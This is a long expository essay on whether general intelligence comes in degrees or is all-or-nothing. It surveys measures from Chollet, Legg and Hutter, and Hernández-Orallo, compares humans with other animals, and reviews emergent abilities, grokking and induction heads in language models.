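LeCun and Hassabis disagree largely about the word "general". Both accept that people can learn many kinds of things, that no finite system is best at everything, and that people are slower and more forgetful than computers. LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which many others would call AGI. At Davos in January 2026, both said that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder later reported that Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years.

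They do disagree about some facts, such as whether a single system can learn many things without being much worse at each than a specialist. Researchers can test this by training general and specialized systems with the same resources and comparing them. The answer may differ from one field to another.

Another question is whether people have blind spots that no tool can remove. This is hard to test because, if LeCun is right that we can't perceive our blind spots, the lack of a convincing example isn't evidence against them. Chess may come closest to providing one. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and in some of these the shortest forced win takes more than 500 moves. Anyone can look up the right move, but grandmasters can't explain what most of the moves are for. They may not have found the right concepts yet, or the concepts may be too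 complicated for a human mind. There may also be nothing to explain, if the moves win only because every alternative happens to fail.

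## Measuring generality by degree

Chollet writes that general intelligence is "not a binary property", meaning that it varies with scope, efficiency and generalization difficulty, which also appear in his formula. Suppose Anna can learn any job in a bakery and Ben can learn any job in town, so Ben has the wider scope. Clara can learn the same jobs as Ben, but she is more efficient, needing a month where he needs a year. Defenders of the all-or-nothing view would answer that Ben and Clara have the same general intelligence and differ only in speed, and they would doubt that anyone like Anna exists.

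Chollet also sorts systems more roughly, by how far they generalize. A noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every position doesn't generalize at all. A program that has seen many photographs of cats and dogs and can label new ones generalizes locally. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalize broadly. People generalize to an extreme degree, because they can take up tasks that share only abstract features with what they have done before. Although Chollet treats generalization as a spectrum, he uses the word "generality" only for this last stage, and only within the range of human experience.

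His formula for learning efficiency is one way to put a number on the spectrum. Other researchers have proposed measures that count different things.

### Success in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent keeps the coins whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

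Their measure adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward never exceeds 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

*V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of μ, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra digit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they give simpler ones more weight because intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, if an IQ test gives the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

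By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores lower than a very simple learning program. The program keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, then takes that action nine times out of ten and acts at random otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would get some reward in almost any environment with a pattern, while Deep Blue would get almost none outside chess. A version that also remembers its previous action scores higher still, because it can learn, for example, to alternate between two buttons. The scale has no point at which an agent becomes general. AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, is at the top. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind us, since much of the human brain specializes in processing input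 from our own senses.

Chollet's formula gives no credit for answers that a system's makers stored in advance, but Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of answers. They also ignore how much computation an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person. Their measure does favor quick learning, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime.

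*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that a continuous measure shows gradual progress better than the pass-or-fail Turing test. It also notes that nobody can apply the universal intelligence measure directly to real agents, because no program can compute *K*. Legg and Hutter therefore suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments.

The measure covers every computable environment but favors simple ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A complexity of 100 means 100 binary digits, about as much information as twelve characters of text. If chess takes 1,000 more binary digits to describe than the coin game, perfect chess adds less than 1/10³⁰⁰ as much to the score as success at the coin game.

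### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Like the complexities in Chollet's formula, *K* depends on the machine or language chosen, so Legg and Hutter have to pick a universal Turing machine as their "reference machine". Suppose only two environments counted, a maze and a game of chess. If the maze takes 4 binary digits to describe and chess takes 8, their weights are 1/16 and 1/256. A perfect maze-solver that can't play chess then scores sixteen times as much as a perfect chess player that can't solve mazes. On a machine with a built-in command for chess, the lengths could be reversed, and the chess player would score higher.

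Legg and Hutter knew that switching reference machines could change the ranking. The switch alters program lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. They expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. But a small change in program length can greatly change an environment's weight, because 20 extra binary digits divide the weight by about a million.

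Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the ranking of agents can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left of two levers, they construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. By choosing the machine, they can bring the lever-presser's score as close as they like to the maximum. They can also bring AIXI's score as close as they like to the minimum, if AIXI's design assumes a different machine.

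An agent may never recover from such a bad starting assumption. If it expects disaster from the right-hand lever, it will never press it, so it will never learn that nothing would have happened. A weather forecaster would recover, because she sees the next day's weather whatever she predicted.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They report that nobody has found a principled way to single out a natural machine, so asking for a reasonable choice doesn't solve the problem, even though their own machines are contrived and nobody would choose one to compare real systems. Every reference machine still ranks agents by degree, so the result doesn't make generality all-or-nothing. But "how general is this system?" has no answer until someone says which environments count and how much. Chollet accepts this and chooses tasks that people can learn. Legg and Hutter had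 hoped for a measure that didn't depend on any species or culture, and having to pick a reference machine brings back the kind of choice they wanted to avoid.

### Capability and generality

A single score also can't show whether a system does a few things very well or many things fairly well. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two numbers. Capability reflects the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve, and generality reflects how consistently it solves tasks up to that difficulty. Unlike the g factor, both describe a single system without comparing it with a population.

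Suppose a test has 100 tasks across ten domains, with one task in each domain at every difficulty level from 1 to 10. An all-rounder solves levels 1 to 5 in every domain. A specialist solves all ten levels in five domains and nothing in the other five. Each solves 50 tasks, so their average scores don't distinguish them.

Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system solves, and let level 1 cover difficulties from 0 to 1, level 2 from 1 to 2, and so on. For the all-rounder, ψ is 1 up to difficulty 5 and 0 above it. For the specialist it is one half throughout. Capability is the area under this curve:

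all-rounder: 5 × 1 = 5

specialist: 10 × ½ = 5

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then calculate a "spread", which is zero when a system's successes fill the scale from the easy end without gaps:

spread = √(2*M* − capability²)

*M* is the area under the curve *h* × ψ(*h*), so it grows as more of the successes lie at high difficulties. It is 12.5 for the all-rounder and 25 for the specialist, which gives

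all-rounder: √(25 − 25) = 0

specialist: √(50 − 25) = 5

Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so it is infinite for the all-rounder and 0.2 for the specialist. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescale generality to run from −1 to 1 so that they can compare different tests. The table adds a system that solves only the harder half of the tasks in every domain.

| System | Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
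|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | Levels 1–5, all domains | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Specialist | Levels 1–10, five domains | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Hard half only | Levels 6–10, all domains | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

A system that solved only level 1 in every domain would also have a generality of 1, with a capability of 1. A system can therefore be fully general with very little ability, as the first large language models were. A fully general system is also predictable, because if it solves a task, it will solve every easier one.

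Measured generality mostly lies between 0 and 1. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes and asked them to find the route that collected the most dots. Average generality was 0.31, and about 13 per cent of people scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. Another 48 people averaged 0.45 on a test of continuing letter series such as "a, d, g, j". Two programs that look for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some hard series with regular steps and missed easy series of other types. Generality was close to zero for ten rats that had to tell new smells from up to 72 old ones, so the number of smells to remember hardly predicted whether a rat would succeed.

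Each of these tests uses a single kind of task, so the figures measure how consistently people, programs and rats perform on that kind of task, not how many domains they can handle. The formula doesn't take domains into account, so a system that solved a random half of the tasks at every level in all ten domains would still score 0, the same as the specialist.

The result also depends on how we measure difficulty. If we rated every task in the specialist's five domains as easier than every task in the others, the specialist would count as fully general without solving anything new. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to rate difficulty by the resources a task requires, such as the number of items to remember. For the letter series, they use a measure that combines the length of a program with its running time. This measure is less arbitrary than asking which tasks people find hard, but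 someone still has to choose it, as with Legg and Hutter's reference machine.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a coarser scale in *Levels of AGI*. It has five levels of performance above "no AI". An emerging system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A competent system reaches the median of skilled adults, an expert system the 90th percentile, and a virtuoso system the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone. The paper applies these levels separately to narrow and general systems. Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue as a narrow virtuoso and ChatGPT as emerging AGI, and placed no general system at a higher level.

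The scale can describe a system that is broad but mediocre or brilliant but narrow, but it grades only performance in steps. Breadth has just two columns, narrow and general, and a system belongs at a general level if it meets that level's standard on most of a wide range of mental tasks. The specialist in the worked example masters exactly half of the domains, so one more could move it from narrow to general. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the range and what share of them a system must master. Their scheme thus treats generality itself as a cut-off, although it is often cited in support of a graded view of AGI.

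### Ten abilities in one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, grade breadth as well. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy and grew out of Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence. They gave each ability a weight of 10 per cent and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100 per cent means AGI. The table gives their results for two OpenAI models, which newer ones have since replaced.

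| Ability (maximum 10 each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

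The profiles are more informative than the totals. GPT-4 knew a lot but could hardly reason about anything new. GPT-5 had closed much of that gap and handled sound and images better, but it had made no progress on storing new information. Later models would probably score higher on reasoning about new problems, given how well they have done on the ARC tests. Their storage scores would depend on whether saved notes count. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test each ability directly, so that a system can't use one to make up for the lack of another, and keeping notes looks like a way of doing that.

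Chollet would object to including the first three rows. He argues that tests of generality should leave out crystallized abilities such as reading and writing, because a system that acquires skills efficiently will develop them anyway. The three rows, which cover knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, account for 18 of GPT-4's 27 points and 29 of GPT-5's 57. Without them, GPT-4 would have 9 points out of 70, or 13 per cent, and GPT-5 would have 28, or 40 per cent. The gap between the models would shrink from 30 points to 19, but GPT-5's score would be about three times GPT-4's instead of about twice. Hendrycks and colleagues have a reason to include these abilities, since they are comparing machines with educated adults, who have them. These are different standards, and a machine might meet either one first.

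### Averages and minimums

An average score can hide a severe deficit. H.M., a patient who could reason but not form lasting memories, would have scored 90 per cent if he had earned full marks on nine abilities and zero for memory storage. The missing ability would have kept him from using the other nine for anything that took more than one sitting.

We could instead score a system by its weakest ability. H.M. would then get 0, and someone with 60 per cent on all ten abilities would get 60, even though H.M.'s average is much higher.

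The better choice depends on how tasks use the abilities. In a quiz where each question draws on only one of the ten, a system with a single zero fails a tenth of the questions, and the average describes it accurately. In a job that needs all ten, the same system fails completely, and the minimum describes it better. Choosing a method therefore means assuming something about what the system will have to do. Most work that lasts for months is more like the job than the quiz, at least in its need for memory.

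But the minimum has faults too. A blind mathematician would score close to zero, because visual processing is one of the ten abilities, yet hardly anyone would say that she lacks general intelligence. H.M. would score about the same, even though his lack of lasting memory kept him from mastering a profession and her lack of sight doesn't keep her from doing mathematics. The minimum also gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0, so it doesn't measure any of the progress between them.

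The minimum also depends on how we divide the abilities. If we merged memory storage and retrieval into one ability, GPT-5 would score 4 out of 20 on it, and its lowest score would rise from 0 to 20 per cent without any change to the model. If we divided the abilities finely enough, almost everyone would score zero on at least one.

A compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A system with nine abilities at 100 per cent and one at 10 per cent has an average of 91, a geometric mean of 79 and a minimum of 10. The geometric mean penalizes a weakness more than the average does and still gives credit for strengths, but it too falls to zero if any ability is missing. To treat H.M. and the mathematician differently, a measure would have to include which abilities depend on which others. A list of scores doesn't show these dependencies, and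 they may differ between machines and people.

### Generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model* (November 2025), Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard propose measuring only how generally and reliably AI models perform, instead of asking how intelligent they are. They argue that intelligence tests for AI rest on three assumptions: generality, the aim of building systems that do many things; stability, the belief that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test; and realism, the belief that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence. They think we need only generality.

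Part of their evidence is that models which do better on ARC don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on practical tasks such as answering programming questions. This suggests that ARC scores are a poor guide for choosing a model for office work. It is weaker evidence against the idea that intelligence is a property, because people can prefer an answer for its tone, and an intelligent system may lack the knowledge a practical task needs.

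They also imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot in all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third assumes that a single "athletic intelligence" underlies all three sports, and fails because no single description fits their conflicting demands. But the example assumes that no single underlying ability could serve all three sports, which is the point in dispute.

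Dhar and colleagues define generality as average performance over a range of tasks. They note that an average can't distinguish a system that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest, so they add a measure of spread that they attribute to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But their formula measures how far a system's successes lie from the average difficulty of those successes, while the original measures from the easy end of the scale. In their worked example, the all-rounder and the system that solves only the hard half both get a spread of 3.2, so they count as equally general. A system that solved all 100 tasks would get 9.1 and count as less general than the specialist, which gets 6.5. The original formula avoids this problem, and their argument would work as well with it.

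Even with a better formula, a measure of performance alone would not distinguish quick learning from thorough preparation. Chollet designed his formula to capture that difference. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that their two numbers can also describe how well a system learns, if the tests control what it has learned beforehand, but their own experiments measured only existing ability.

### What the scales leave open

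Defenders of the all-or-nothing view can accept all of these measures. Suppose a hundred people travel down a river for an hour, some swimming and others holding on to driftwood. The distances they cover would form a smooth scale, and a fast current might carry some of the drifters past the slower swimmers. Similarly, defenders can argue that the scales rank what systems achieve but don't show whether some systems have a mechanism that others lack. Ruthenis, for example, allows that whole minds can be more or less general while the planning mechanism inside them is either present or absent.

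The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose account of scientific concepts Chen uses, distinguished between concepts that classify things, concepts that compare them and concepts that measure them. Science often uses all three for the same subject. We call a patient feverish, say that she is hotter than yesterday, and record her temperature as 39.2 °C. Measuring temperature doesn't make "feverish" meaningless, but it also doesn't show that fever is a separate condition with its own cause. Doctors had to learn that by studying how the body regulates its temperature.

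Dhar and colleagues would reply that a hidden property adds nothing to what we can observe. The river example suggests an answer. When the river opens into a lake, the drifters stop and the swimmers carry on. We could have predicted this if we knew who could swim, but not from the distances alone. Similarly, average performance on familiar tasks is a poor guide to performance in domains unlike any of them, which is where a general mechanism would matter most.

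Even if general intelligence depends on a mechanism that a system either has or lacks, the mechanism's effects can be measured by degree. If systems with the mechanism do much better in unfamiliar domains than systems without it, a scale that includes those domains should eventually show the difference. If it never does, the mechanism may still exist, but it would no longer explain why some systems are more general than others.

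## Whether generality appears suddenly in animals and in AI training

If general intelligence depends on a mechanism that a mind either has or lacks, our ancestors must have acquired it at some point, as must any AI system that gains it in training. Nobody can observe the change in our ancestors, but researchers can compare people with living animals and test AI models at many stages of development. Both comparisons show large gaps and sharp jumps, but researchers disagree about the causes.

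### Differences between human and animal minds

Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental faculties of people and other animals "do not differ in kind, although immensely in degree". He thought countless small steps filled the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape, which he considered much wider than the gap between an ape and a person. Some of his evidence was poor, such as his claim that dogs have a sense of humour and show something like modesty when they beg for food too often.

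Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that a deep gap separates human minds from those of every other living species. Animals notice relations between things they can perceive, such as which of two sticks is longer. They think only people reason about relations between relations. The question "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?" requires this, because ducks and tigers look nothing alike and the answer depends on the relation the two pairs share. Children take time to learn to reason this way. Preschoolers often answer "duckling", according to *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees*.

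Many animals pass a simpler test that seems to need the same ability. The animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, baboons and pigeons have passed versions of this test. In *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011) found that capuchins, which are South American monkeys, can pass it too.

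Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by judging how varied each picture is, without any idea of sameness. They cite an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned the task with sets of sixteen icons. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, is 4 bits for sixteen different icons, 1 bit for two different icons, and 0 for any number of identical icons. When the experimenters cut the sets to two icons, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons still recognised "same" but fell to chance on "different", as we would expect if they had learned to tell 4 bits from 0 and now had to tell 1 bit from 0. In another study, baboons had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort food from other things. They needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they could reliably judge whether two new objects belonged to the same category, food or non-food.

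One chimpanzee, Sarah, seemed to do better, accepting that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. But nobody has repeated the result, and later tests with coloured shapes found that she was counting how many features changed within each pair, so she treated a change of colour and shape the same as a change of size and shading. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* concludes that a few observations suggest animals can learn relations, but that this needs more research.

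Penn and colleagues claim less than their title suggests, and they concede in a footnote that all differences in biology are ultimately matters of degree. They think people come much closer than other animals to working like a symbol system, a machine that combines symbols by exact rules. They also expect different species to have different features of such a system, to varying degrees. The discontinuity they describe is a large gap between living species. Suddendorf's *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the gap to the extinction of our closest relatives. If Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* were alive to be tested, we might see intermediate scores.

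The journal printed Penn and colleagues' paper with replies from other researchers. Gordon Burghardt compared the gap to the difference between ice and water, which is real although temperature varies smoothly. Penn and colleagues answered that human and animal brains differ in more than a single quantity, such as size, so they can't be placed on one scale like temperature. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton pointed to scrub-jays that moved their stored food if another bird had watched them hide it. Only jays that had once stolen another bird's food did this. Emery and Clayton think these jays imagined what the watcher would do. Penn and colleagues think general rules about how birds behave would be enough to explain the behavior.

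Others objected to how researchers make such comparisons. People get spoken instructions and animals don't, and R. Allen Gardner complained that experimenters compared caged chimpanzees with children from suburban homes. Wasserman (2008) suggests in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* that the right early experience might lead animals to more advanced relational thought.

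Later experiments have narrowed the gap without closing it. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, two crows learned to peck brackets in nested order, such as "{ }", and then did the same with pairs they had never seen together. But shallow nesting needs only a small fixed memory, as the bracket-reading machine with ten states showed, and few people can follow five nested clauses without paper. In *Relational reasoning in wild bumblebees revisited*, Martin-Ordas (2023) tested one explanation of the gap, that animals attend to relations and neglect the objects themselves. Her bumblebees matched by object when the objects were far apart, so that explanation looks doubtful, though there may be another.

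Sceptics can attribute almost any success of this sort to a simpler trick, much as Ruthenis's template hypothesis can explain almost anything a language model does. The best evidence for a gap is therefore the pattern of animals' failures, such as the baboons' trouble with two icons. This pattern shows that people and baboons solve the task differently, but it can't rule out the possibility of something in between.

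### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans differed from apes only in having more general intelligence, we would expect them to do better at everything. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. All of them did the same sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Some tasks were about the physical world, and others were about what people were doing or trying to communicate. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for the two groups of tasks and some examples.

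| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Following a reward as containers change places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following a person's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
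| Seeing what a person tried and failed to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Overall, the children were no better than the chimpanzees at physical problems but far better at social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, which later give them access to everything else their group knows. They also suggest that humans might instead be distinguished by a general understanding of unseen causes, which is closer to what Penn and colleagues propose. The children did better at physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause, such as what was making a noise, and other people's intentions are hidden causes too.

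The social gap depends heavily on the copying task, which had only three trials but counted for a third of the social score, as much as communication or understanding other minds. Without it, the children would average about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees about 49, so the gap would shrink from 38 points to 20. Humans also ran all the tests. The researchers report no sign that apes do better with their own species on such tasks, but copying a human adult probably still comes more naturally to a toddler than to an ape.

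The ages also matter, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old child would beat them at almost everything on the list. Herrmann and colleagues would attribute the child's later progress to culture and teaching. Someone who believes in a general human mechanism could say that it matures after two and a half. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single test at one age.

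### A general factor in other primates

Psychologists have also looked for something like the g factor in other primates. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 species: inventing new behaviours, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions. Species that often did one tended to do the others often too, even after the researchers allowed for how much scientists had studied each species. The researchers concluded that high general intelligence had evolved at least four times among primates.

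Results within a single species are mixed. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues analysed the individual scores from their tests of children and chimpanzees. Both groups had a spatial factor. The chimpanzees had one other factor, while the children had two others, one physical and one social. Hopkins and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable*, gave much the same tests to 99 other chimpanzees and did find a general factor. They attributed about half of its variation to genes.

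These factors have the same weakness as the human one, because overlapping narrow processes could produce the correlations. But they make it harder to describe animals as having only a collection of unconnected abilities. If some monkeys are better than others at many unrelated tasks, some breadth existed before humans did. A defender of the binary view can accept this, since an animal could have broad abilities, or even be unusually clever, and still lack whatever makes every domain accessible.

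### Why humans achieved so much so quickly

The binary side's best evidence from evolution is how far human achievements exceed those of chimpanzees. The two lines separated about six million years ago, a short time in evolution, and our brains are roughly three times the size of an ape's. Yet people have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees use twigs to fish for termites. People also do particle physics and design bridges, although our ancestors didn't survive by doing either. Our lineage therefore seems to have acquired a single new ability that made all these fields possible at once.

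The dates support this argument less than they first appear to. People with brains about as large as ours lived some 300,000 years ago, while farming is about 12,000 years old and most technology is far younger. Our brains can hardly have improved enough in the last three centuries to explain steam engines, antibiotics and computers. Knowledge had accumulated, and each generation started with more of it. Defenders can say, as Ruthenis does, that the ability was there from the start and took time to show. But in that case the speed of the achievement shows how fast culture grows, and we can't use it to work out how fast the ability arrived.

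Herrmann and colleagues think that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. If so, much of what looks like individual intelligence comes from absorbing what other people have worked out, and evolution needed only to make our ancestors better at learning from each other. A small improvement in such learning can have a large effect. Suppose a group invents ten new techniques in each generation and forgets 10 per cent of those it had. Its stock will level off at 100, where it loses ten and gains ten. If an equally inventive group forgets only 1 per cent, its stock will level off at 1,000, and if it forgets nothing, its stock will grow without limit. This is the geometric series from the debate with Ruthenis, with generations in place of thoughts.

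Experiments suggest that apes have some of this ability. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave groups of young children and chimpanzees a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the third stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in thirty hours. The children copied and taught one another and shared their rewards. But van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees a food dispenser that none of them worked out alone in three months. After some were trained to use it, 14 others learned from them. Chimpanzees can therefore pass on a skill they would not have discovered themselves, which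 researchers had often considered a human speciality.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also objects that the sudden appearance of science doesn't show that partial intelligence is hard to achieve, because evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for science. If it had been selecting for science, it might have produced creatures with ape-sized brains that did science badly.

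The cultural explanation leaves open why only one lineage began to accumulate knowledge on this scale. Penn and colleagues make this point against Louise Barrett, who suggested that the human revolution happened outside the head, in the tools and diagrams people make. People must bring something of their own to these tools. That could be a new general mechanism, better copying, a longer childhood, or some combination of such things. Culture can explain how far we got without a new general mechanism, but it doesn't rule one out.

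### Abrupt gains in language models

AI offers a better record, because researchers can train a series of models that differ mainly in size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then did clearly better from about 13 billion parameters. Nobody could have predicted this improvement from the smaller models' scores. Wei and colleagues list dozens of such cases, but they also warn that strict scoring might hide gradual progress.

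Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way tasks are scored explains most emergent abilities. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Chance that all 20 are right |
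|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

If each correct step earns credit, the model's score improves modestly, from 16 to 19.8, but if only perfect answers count, the model appears to go from useless to competent. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the sharp jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over 92 per cent of the reported jumps in one large collection of tests came from two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They then made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

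This is a good reason not to infer a new mechanism from a jump in test results. But the jump can still be real for whoever needs the task done, since a bridge design with one fatal error in 20 calculations is unusable. The example also assumes that the model never notices its mistakes. If a model with an accuracy of 0.80 learned to catch and repair half of them, its effective accuracy would be 0.90 and its chance of finishing would rise from about 1 per cent to about 12 per cent. Learning to check its work would help with every long task at once, so it might look like the arrival of generality.

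In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their error in predicting general text. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until this error fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used a continuous score.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and tested skills such as adding longer numbers than those in the training examples. The results were close to all or nothing, in that many copies learned the skill well or hardly at all and few fell in between. But the proportion of successful copies rose smoothly as the models grew. A laboratory that trains only one large model at each size may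 therefore see a sudden gain when the chance of success has risen only from, say, 40 to 60 per cent.

### Changes inside the network

Scores alone can't show whether a network has changed how it works, but researchers have looked inside a few networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock. In one experiment, a network answered almost all of its training examples correctly within a thousand steps but still failed on new ones. After nearly a million steps, long after researchers would normally have stopped training, it began to get the new ones right as well. It seemed to have learned the rule instead of relying on memorized answers.

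Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what had happened in a similar network. It was trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. By the end of training, the network turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, 9 plus 5 becomes 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network did this with sines and cosines at several frequencies and combined the results.

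The researchers could then measure how well this method was developing before it affected the test score. The network first memorized its examples. Over thousands of further passes through the data, it gradually built the rotation method while still relying on memory. Its accuracy on new sums shot up only after it discarded what it had memorized. The network did change its method, but much more slowly than one would guess from the test score.

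Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the same effect in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They found that the model went from memorizing to generalizing at different times for different kinds of material. If general intelligence had arrived all at once, we would expect mathematics, programming and common sense to improve together. They didn't, though a model of that size may have been too small to show a sudden arrival.

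Induction heads are a better candidate for a part that affects everything. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes them as components of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Abernathy" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Abernathy" when "Mrs" appears again. This takes two components in different layers. The first records which word came before each word, and the second uses that record to search.

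In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which is the basis of their ability to learn within a session. One-layer models can't combine components across layers to form these heads, and they showed no such change. When the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could form induction heads, the one-layer models improved in the same way. This is good evidence that one new mechanism can suddenly improve a model's handling of almost any text.

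But even tiny two-layer models have induction heads, and nobody thinks those models have general intelligence. Later work also suggests that induction heads, which seem to switch on suddenly, can be the start of a more gradual development. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 language models and found that learning from examples in the prompt depends mainly on another type of component, which represents the task as a whole. Many of these components started as induction heads and changed their function during training.

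### A steady index and sudden jumps on single tests

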